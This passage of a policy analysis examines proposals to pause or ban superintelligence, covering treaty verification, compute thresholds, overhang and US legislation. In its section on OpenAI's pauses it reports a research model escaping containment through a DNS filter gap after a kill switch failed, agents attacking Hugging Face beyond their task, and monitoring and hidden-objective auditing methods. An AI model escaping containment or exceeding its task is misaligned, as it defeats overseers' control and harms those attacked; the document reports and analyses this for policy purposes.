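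The conditional treaty would be the easiest to sign, because it would require little of governments and companies until the institutes ordered a pause. Like conditional national laws, it has the weakness that a model may become dangerous before anyone detects it. It could also cause disputes between countries. If the American institute found a Chinese model too dangerous and the Chinese institute disagreed, each government would suspect the other of using safety as a pretext to slow a rival.

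The other three proposals avoid that argument by halting development before debating the evidence. Countries would bear the burden of a halt immediately, so governments would need to be convinced of the danger before they signed. *A Narrow Path* at least allows a country to begin without waiting for a treaty, although companies subject to that country's laws would be at a competitive disadvantage until other countries followed.

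### The race objection

Opponents fear that a treaty would leave the country that obeyed it worse off than if nobody had signed. If the US and China both agreed to stop but China secretly built superintelligence, it might gain a decisive military and economic advantage before the US discovered the project. One hidden nuclear warhead would not have that effect, because the US would still have its own. Inspections good enough for nuclear arms control might therefore be too weak for superintelligence. The US would also probably be caught cheating sooner than an authoritarian government would, because open societies are bad at keeping secrets. Trump has described the stakes similarly, telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported.

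Supporters reply that nobody would win a race to build something that nobody could control. A Chinese superintelligence that escaped would threaten China as much as the US, so both governments would gain from stopping. This argument is strong if both governments believe the danger is very high, but weaker if they think it is moderate.

Whether a leader would be tempted to cheat on a treaty depends partly on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that it would be catastrophic and a 90% chance that it would bring victory. Secretly building it would look worthwhile unless the leader considered the catastrophe more than nine times as bad as victory was good. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, cheating would look foolish as soon as the catastrophe was worse than victory was good. Most people would consider human extinction far more than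 nine times as bad as losing a race, but a leader might expect a smaller disaster or trust the country's engineers to prevent one. Persuading governments of the danger may therefore matter as much as inspecting their data centers.

Even if both sides would prefer a joint halt, each may break the treaty and build superintelligence if it thinks the other is already doing so. A treaty needs verification partly to reassure governments that want to comply.

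Few companies make the parts for advanced AI chips, which should make it easier for inspectors to track new chips from a small number of factories to declared data centers. Scher and colleagues write that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that the chips need.

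China is building its own supply chain, however, and many chips have already gone missing. The paper estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Taiwan's status would also complicate negotiations, since Beijing would object to treating it as a separate country. The paper suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts without being a party to the main nuclear treaty.

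How much a cheater could achieve depends on how many chips it could hide. The table combines the paper's judgments about detection with the time a run of 10²⁶ operations would take at the speeds assumed earlier.

| Hidden H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 years | Probably quite hard |
| 1,000 | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
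| 100,000 | 12 days | Easy |

A project that could finish such a run within a few months would be about as large as the sites that intelligence agencies can probably find by their size, heat and electricity use. This is the best answer to the fear of a secret project, but a cheater might need far fewer operations if it had better algorithms, or might divide its chips among several sites. It could also hide chips inside a declared data center and report them as broken, so the draft would count broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction.

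Company leaders such as Amodei and Hassabis have made the race look less inevitable by offering to slow down if others do. These offers suggest that at least some companies would not oppose a treaty. But they require nothing of the companies until others accept, and they do not bind any Chinese company. Amodei also opposes a full halt, so his support for slowing down does not extend to the treaties described here.

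### China's position

China has shown interest in shared safety measures but has not publicly offered to halt AI development. At the September summit, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Beijing has described dialogue with the US as a way to advance AI, which is a different goal from halting it (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). After Trump visited Beijing in May, researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

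Others in China are more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators believed Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, and argued that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. That suspicion would make chip tracking a difficult part of any treaty, because Chinese officials might regard it as another American attempt to control China's chip supply.

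International regulation has some support in China. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by former heads of state and AI experts. The declaration rejects the idea that competition between countries matters more than public safety, but it calls for regulation and a wider global dialogue, not a halt. Zeng's signature also does not commit the Chinese government to these positions.

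China has reasons both to support a halt and to oppose one. A halt would stop the US from extending its lead in AI, but it could also make that lead permanent, and the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would put American inspectors inside Chinese data centers. The two governments agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up a profitable technology or admit inspectors, so that agreement is only weak evidence that they could agree to a halt.

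### What governments had done by December 2026

Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22. Sanders urged him to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi that week. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. Barrett noted that technology executives were also urging the UN to act.

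The administration wanted something much smaller. Two days before the speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries set up a system to warn each other about AI incidents. He left export controls on chips out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out avoided a dispute, but any treaty that tracked chips would have to address them.

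Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24 and 25. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements. The difference could cause trouble, because a future promise to limit "super intelligence" might mean all AI to the White House and something much narrower to everyone else.

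Neither government promised to limit its AI development. Mills reports that Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By November 17, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

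On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet again the following week in Shenzhen. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow down.

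These talks could still be a first step toward a treaty. Scher and colleagues describe how the two governments could first build trust through declarations and shared information, then open secure communication channels and warn each other before major training runs. Only later would they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. On this path, the incident channel is an early step. A useful next step would be for the governments to give each other advance notice of large training runs, which would let both practice exchanging information without requiring either to stop.

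Progress at the UN was slower. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot impose a framework himself. The Security Council can pass binding measures, but the US and China can each veto them. Even if countries met Guterres's deadline, they would be almost a year later than the Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked.

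On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could honor it and still train a model of any size. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

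## How a pause would end, and what would happen meanwhile

A government that stopped AI development, by treaty or by its own law, would need a way to decide when to let it resume. The table compares the main options.

| Lifting condition | Example | Who certifies it | Can it be met? | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period | The 2023 letter's six months | Nobody needs to | Always | Supporters of a longer halt, if lawmakers extend it |
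| Scientific consensus and public support | The 2025 statement | Nobody named | Perhaps never | People who oppose advanced AI for any reason |
| New laws | S. 4214 | Congress | Yes, but it needs a deal on safety, jobs and energy together | Opponents of data centers, and companies that already own many |
| A regulator's rules in force | The Sanders-Casar pause | Presumably the new department | Yes, probably within a few years | An administration that wants the halt to last |
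| None | The Sanders-Casar ban and the UK draft | Nobody | Only repeal would end the ban | Everyone who is content with the ban |

### Who could end a halt

Of the conditions for ending a pause, a fixed period is the hardest to manipulate, but it gives companies little reason to improve safety. They could spend a six-month pause preparing their next training run and start it the day the pause ended.

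If a halt lasts until a regulator has written its rules, companies have a reason to want regulation, but also to lobby for quick and weak rules. An administration hostile to AI could prolong the halt by leaving the rules unfinished. American courts can order an agency to act if it delays unreasonably, but such lawsuits are slow.

There is a precedent in biology. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, until it had a policy for reviewing them. The government didn't finish the policy until December 2017, even though the field was small and it already had agencies that understood it. A new AI department would have to hire staff before it could start on a policy.

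The 2025 statement's condition is harder to turn into law. Lawmakers would have to choose whose opinion counted as scientific consensus, and many of the best-informed researchers work for companies that would profit from a finding of safety. Lawmakers could ask a national academy of sciences to judge safety, then vote on the public's behalf themselves.

Even if scientists concluded that development could proceed safely, the ban might not end. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990 using the best scientific advice. Its scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. The moratorium is still in force because many member countries oppose whaling for other reasons. Supporters of the 2025 statement might be happy with a similar result, since they want public consent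 as well as safety. But AI companies would have good reason to doubt that safety research alone would ever get the ban lifted.

### Repealing a permanent ban

A legislature can repeal even a "permanent" ban by passing another ordinary law, because each Congress or Parliament has the same lawmaking power as the one before. American alcohol prohibition was harder to end because it was part of the Constitution, which none of the AI bills would amend. Repealing Prohibition took another constitutional amendment in 1933.

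Repealing a superintelligence ban would be difficult in the US, where the Senate's 60-vote hurdle would normally let 41 senators block repeal for as long as they held their seats. A UK government with a majority in the House of Commons could repeal a ban much more easily, since the House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year. The main effect of leaving out an end date is therefore that those who want to restart development must win a vote instead of waiting for the ban to expire.

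A president could also weaken a ban without repealing it. When the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership took effect in January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order several times while negotiating a sale. AI executives who relied on a similar order would take a bigger risk. Prosecutors have five years to charge most federal crimes, so a later administration could still seek prison sentences.

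### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A halt that relies on a compute threshold gets weaker each year, even if nobody repeals it, because the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of k each year, then after n years a threshold of T operations permits a model as capable as one that would originally have needed T × kⁿ operations.

The best-known estimate of k comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which makes k about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so k could be from 1.8 to 5.3. The table applies the unrounded values of k to the 10²⁴ limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

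| Years after the halt begins | Slow progress (k = 1.8) | Central estimate (k = 2.8) | Fast progress (k = 5.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8×10²⁴ | 2.8×10²⁴ | 5.3×10²⁴ |
| 3 | 5.9×10²⁴ | 2.3×10²⁵ | 1.5×10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.0×10²⁵ | 1.8×10²⁶ | 4.1×10²⁷ |
| 10 | 3.8×10²⁶ | 3.3×10²⁸ | 1.7×10³¹ |

On the central estimate, a legal run could match what once took 10²⁶ operations after about 4.4 years (range 2.8 to 7.8 years). Regulators could prevent this by dividing the threshold by k each year. After five years, the threshold would be about 5.5×10²¹ operations, which the university cluster of 32 chips described earlier could perform in two days. Inspectors would then have to supervise ordinary academic computing as well as a few giant data centers.

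The calculation may overstate the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains depended on scale and that small models had improved much more slowly. A low threshold would therefore erode more slowly than the table suggests. A halt would also reduce k if it stopped researchers from testing new methods in large experiments, and the draft treaty would restrict the research itself.

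On the other hand, the estimate ends in 2023, before AI was doing much of the research. The best recent evidence of faster progress concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes METR's plot of figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss as much as more than five years at the old one.

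These figures don't give a new value for k, because a model's loss also falls when a company trains it with more compute. They may also be less dramatic than they look. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a little data. Even so, anyone setting a threshold in 2026 should take the right-hand column of the table seriously.

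### Limits on loss instead of compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) partly to propose a different kind of limit. His counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies would agree on levels of loss and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This would create a series of short pauses, each ending when its milestone was met.

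A limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms improved, because an algorithm that made a model predict text more accurately would lower its loss and bring the company to the limit sooner. But different companies' losses are hard to compare, because their models divide text into pieces in different ways and learn from different data. The companies would also certify their own milestones unless a government or an outside evaluator did it.

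The bigger weakness is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. It also worries that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

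*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described the same problem in laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs. It cited evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" as companies turned to models that reason for longer. OpenAI's figures show that pretraining has since improved rapidly again, so a lasting limit would have to cover both pretraining and longer reasoning.

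### The overhang argument

Opponents of a pause argue that it could make AI development more dangerous by causing a sudden jump when it ends. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It preferred an early and gradual transition to advanced AI, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers are not yet using for training.

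Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years but lets companies keep building data centers and studying algorithms. If the compute available for the largest run keeps doubling every six months, it grows 16 times. If better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful each year, each operation becomes about 8 times as useful over the two years. The first run after the halt could then be equivalent to one about 128 times as large as the last run before it. Without a halt, companies would have made the same progress in several smaller steps, and evaluators could have studied the models produced at each step.

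Supporters of a halt have several good replies. The jump would at most bring AI to the level it would have reached without the halt, and society would have had two extra years to prepare. The stock of chips would also probably grow more slowly than in the example, because investors fund new data centers largely in the hope of better models.

Lawmakers could also limit how much computing power and algorithmic progress accumulate during a pause. S. 4214 would stop companies from adding data centers, and the draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms and faster chips. The overhang argument applies most strongly to a pause that halts only training.

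It would probably be best to lift the halt gradually. If a regulator let the effective size of the largest training run double only every six months, closing the 128-fold gap would take seven doublings, or three and a half years. The SAFE AI Act's limit on growth could work this way. But the regulator would have to keep its power after the halt, and companies with idle chips would press hard for an immediate return to full speed.

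OpenAI's loss figures may be a small example of an overhang. According to Mowshowitz, the company's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved enormously. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the jump mostly to OpenAI having failed for two years to scale up pretraining. When the company solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large supply of chips at once. Greg Brockman had described one model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

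If gw is right, the case supports the idea that unused chips and ideas can produce a sudden burst of progress, and suggests that some of the recent acceleration is temporary. But OpenAI still made large gains through reinforcement learning in the meantime, so the case can't show how big the jump would be after a halt that stopped that work too. METR's work on Anthropic also points to a rival explanation for the acceleration, that AI itself is speeding up the research.

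### OpenAI's two pauses

The closest thing to a trial of a pause came in the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI restricted its own work. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its engineers then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks.

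OpenAI used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and from one another, and to remove shared services that an agent could exploit. It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of models above a set capability level. An automated monitor now alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this increased the compute needed for the monitored inference by about 20%. Many Astra jobs were still waiting for the new security controls when the company announced the pause on August 18, and it moved safety research to the front of the queue.

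OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also revising its main safety policy, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching the critical levels it described.

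On September 20, about a month after that announcement, a research model got limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model had found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, and announced on October 23 that it had resumed. Before restarting reinforcement learning and internal use, it tightened its security and barred frontier training from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By November, OpenAI also had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

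These pauses show that a company can stop part of its work quickly and use the time well when it has a specific fault to fix. But two weeks was not enough, as a model got past the improved safeguards a month later. Neither pause was long enough to make much difference to alignment research, and OpenAI did not have to agree with anyone else about when to restart.

They are much weaker evidence about a national halt. OpenAI chose which projects to stop, kept its income and knew that it could resume whenever it liked. It did not have to prove to a regulator or a foreign government that it had stopped. Its chips also had other uses. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra was so high in September that the company temporarily refused new subscribers to its $200 plan. The two cases did not test whether, during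 a long halt, companies would keep their staff, rivals would cheat or governments would stay committed. Altman discussed a voluntary industry-wide pause with his staff that month, but Siddiqui notes that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach.

### Safety research without new frontier models

A long pause would help most if researchers could make AI safer without building more capable models. Amodei's objection that weak models teach researchers little is stronger for a long halt than for a short one. Some dangerous behavior appears only when models are capable enough. Before 2026, for example, nobody could have studied hundreds of agents organizing a cyberattack on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, similarly describes "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

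Researchers still have much to learn from existing models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left more records than METR could study thoroughly. Researchers could spend years working out why those agents ignored signs that they had exceeded their task, and whether a change in training would prevent it. A halt of a year or two would probably do little harm to safety research if the law let researchers keep and study existing frontier models. After ten years, the lack of stronger models could become a serious obstacle, because nobody would know whether solutions developed on the old models worked on stronger ones.

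It is also unclear what evidence would show that a superintelligence was controllable, since nobody could safely build one to test it. Researchers would need methods that worked on successive generations of models. For instance, they could predict how a new model would behave under pressure before they tested it. A long record of correct predictions would be more convincing than a model that passed its tests.

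They could also train models with known flaws and see whether other researchers found the flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had much less access to the model. That is encouraging, but the model was not smart enough to make a serious effort to deceive the teams, and a superintelligence might be.

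OpenAI now thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI accepts that AI developers can't yet match the rigor of those industries. A regulator could still use safety cases to lift a halt in stages, approving one modest increase in capability at a time. This would provide evidence from stronger models, but it would mean giving up the idea that science can settle whether such models are safe before anyone builds them, so some supporters of a ban would reject it.

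### A delay until 2040

The main alternative to an outright ban is to accept that superintelligence is coming and delay it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the US and China act together to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

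The plan has four principles, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- **Buying time.** Countries would forbid AI research to automate itself into a rapid explosion of progress, so that AI advanced at closer to its historical speed.
- **Open research.** Frontier training centers would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centers that serve customers would stay private.
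- **Several leaders.** Companies in different countries would reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project gained an overwhelming lead.
- **Reversibility.** If the deal collapsed, the chips added since it began would be destroyed, for example through kill switches controlled by the rival country.

Reversibility addresses part of the overhang problem, since neither side could keep the chips it had built up during the deal. But researchers would still have the better algorithms they had discovered, and the rule on open research would spread those algorithms to everyone. That would help outside experts find mistakes, but it would also let a secret project copy the best methods. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", in which case a cheater would need only the chips.

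The plan would let companies keep improving their models under supervision and let researchers study each new generation, which avoids one of the hardest features of a ban. It might also be more acceptable to governments that want the benefits of AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. People who think superintelligence can't be controlled would take little comfort in reaching it ten years later. The plan also requires closer cooperation between the United States and China than a domestic ban does, including inspections that both sides trust.

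Its authors admit that the politics are difficult, and events since July have made the timing worse. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at his summit with Xi. On November 10, the AI Futures Project published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that forecast is right, the two governments would have to agree on a slowdown years sooner than the scenario's 2030 date suggests.

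## What reached a vote in the United States, and why

Congress has never voted on whether to pause AI development or ban superintelligence. The closest bills to reach a vote were in California and New York, where legislatures passed measures that would have barred companies from releasing dangerous models. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed the other only after legislators agreed to drop the provision barring releases.

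The table shows how far the main proposals had got by early December 2026, leaving out the data center moratoria.

| Proposal | Legislature | Furthest stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Passed in August 2024, vetoed on September 29 | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Passed in June 2025, signed in December without its bar on release | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 |
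| S. 2938, testing before release | US Senate | Sent to committee, September 29, 2025 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | US House | Sent to two committees, July 23, 2026 | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu-Moran) | US House | Proposed, July 23, 2026 | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 | US Senate | Introduced, September 2026 | None |
| SAFE AI Act | US House | Discussion draft, December 2, 2026 | None |
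| MONITOR Act | US Senate | Introduced, December 3, 2026 | None |

### The federal bills

Sanders and Casar's ban became a formal bill. Roll Call described it as unnumbered on the afternoon of September 23, but the official text that Reason links to has the number S. 5493 and the code for a bill introduced in the Senate. A week before the unveiling, Sanders hosted a briefing where AI researchers spoke to other senators. This was not a committee hearing, which would have needed a Republican chair's agreement.

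S. 2938 was introduced a year earlier and has advanced no further. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it, according to LegisLetter, and only one of the committee's 28 members, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, has cosponsored it. In mid-September 2026 its two sponsors pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same day, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that no vote was scheduled on their bill, on Sanders's, or on a third that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce. Kennedy's bill would require developers to build a way to shut their systems down.

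The FRONTIER Act had the fastest start. It went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, with three original sponsors from each party, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill-tracking site LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House sent the bill to two committees. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was due to be introduced the same day.

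Congress does pass narrow AI bills. In February 2026 the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* listed one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives websites 48 hours to remove them. The House had also passed bills to help small businesses use AI and to study how terrorists might use it. In December 2025 Congress put rules on the military's use of AI into its annual defense bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

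Broader bills usually stall. Members of the 2023–2024 Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills and none became law, according to a Brennan Center count cited in AIPolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. Even bills that clear committee often don't get a floor vote. As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most AI bills never get a vote, so the lack of one on S. 5493 is weak evidence of what members think about a ban.

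### Two states that voted to stop dangerous releases

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32–1, then passed an amended version in August by 30–9. Opposition had grown over the summer, as Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

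Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous in sensitive uses. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security. Overriding his veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48. But two years later, in September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, Fortune reported.

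New York's RAISE Act passed by much wider margins. On paper, both votes were above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But legislators there often agree to amend a bill after passing it in return for the governor's signature, and they removed the bar on dangerous releases in such a deal. Governor Hochul presented the final law as a common standard with California, which by then required only disclosure.

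In both states, most lawmakers were willing to restrict the release of a dangerous model, but a Democratic governor blocked the restriction. Republican control of Congress therefore can't fully explain what happened in Washington.

### The 99–1 vote of July 2025

The most lopsided American vote on an "AI moratorium" concerned a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, not to pause AI development.

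On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One clause barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", other AI systems, or automated decisions. In *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 260 state legislators asked the Senate to remove the clause.

The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, under a procedure that limits it to provisions affecting federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. Blackburn feared the measure would override a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support a day later because she thought the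 exceptions were too weak. Early on July 1, during an all-night series of votes on amendments, the Senate voted 99–1 for her proposal to delete the measure. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

Senators voted 99–1 to reject a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which preserved the states' freedom to pause AI. A headline that called it an "AI moratorium" could easily give the impression that they had refused to pause AI. If the House's clause had become law, New York could not have enforced even the weakened RAISE Act until 2035.

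The margin also overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, since even Cruz voted to delete the clause once he had lost. In September 2025, House Republicans tried again with H.R. 5388, which Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) describes as another "temporary moratorium" on certain state laws. The bill did not get past committee. Republican leaders then failed to attach a similar ban to the defense bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

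The vote does show one way for senators to get around a hostile committee. Sanders could propose a superintelligence ban during a future all-night session on the budget. The amendment would normally need 60 votes because it has little to do with spending, but it would put every senator on record.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws, has been the hardest part of every serious negotiation. AI companies want one national set of rules, so preemption is the main thing they would gain from a federal law. Safety groups don't want to trade existing state laws for federal rules that may be weaker. Each side has had enough allies in Congress to block the other.

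The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that the override made it worse than no law. The Alliance for Secure AI also praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the override, ArcaMax reported. Industry, civil society and labor groups all had objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

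Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that the threat of preemption has also made state legislatures more hesitant to regulate AI, though it cites direct pressure from companies as well. Utah, for example, passed one of the first state AI laws in March 2024 and cut back some of its disclosure rules a year later.

Hashim and colleagues see a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, because the three leading bills of December 2026 all leave stronger state laws in force. This removes the safety groups' main objection, but also the industry's best reason to support a federal law.

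Preemption is a major reason testing and disclosure bills stalled. It matters much less for S. 5493, because opponents of a federal ban on superintelligence would oppose the bill whatever happened to state laws.

### Divisions among safety groups

On September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards, independent audits and no preemption of strong state laws. The letter did not ask for a pause or a ban, although Sanders and Casar had announced their bill two weeks earlier. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. The groups described their requests as a minimum, so some probably wanted more.

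The Alliance for Secure AI, which also signed, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". A senator who wants to act on AI safety can therefore support a milder bill and still have the approval of well-known safety groups.

This probably left the ban with fewer sponsors. It is unlikely to have prevented a vote, because Republican chairs had no plans to take up the ban and even a united coalition of safety groups would have had little influence over them.

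### Why nobody proposed a ban sooner

According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He did so three and a half years after the pause letter, even though polls in April 2023 had found that more people supported a pause than opposed one.

For most of that time, hardly anyone was asking Congress for a ban. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, which is less time than Congress usually needs to pass a law. The debate in Washington that year was about licensing powerful models, an idea OpenAI then supported, as CSIS recounts. The Center for AI Policy published a model bill for a federal AI regulator in 2024, but no member of Congress introduced it. The veto of SB 1047 then led many advocates to ask for disclosure instead. The first widely signed demand for a ban on superintelligence came only in October 2025, when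 the White House was trying to remove AI rules.

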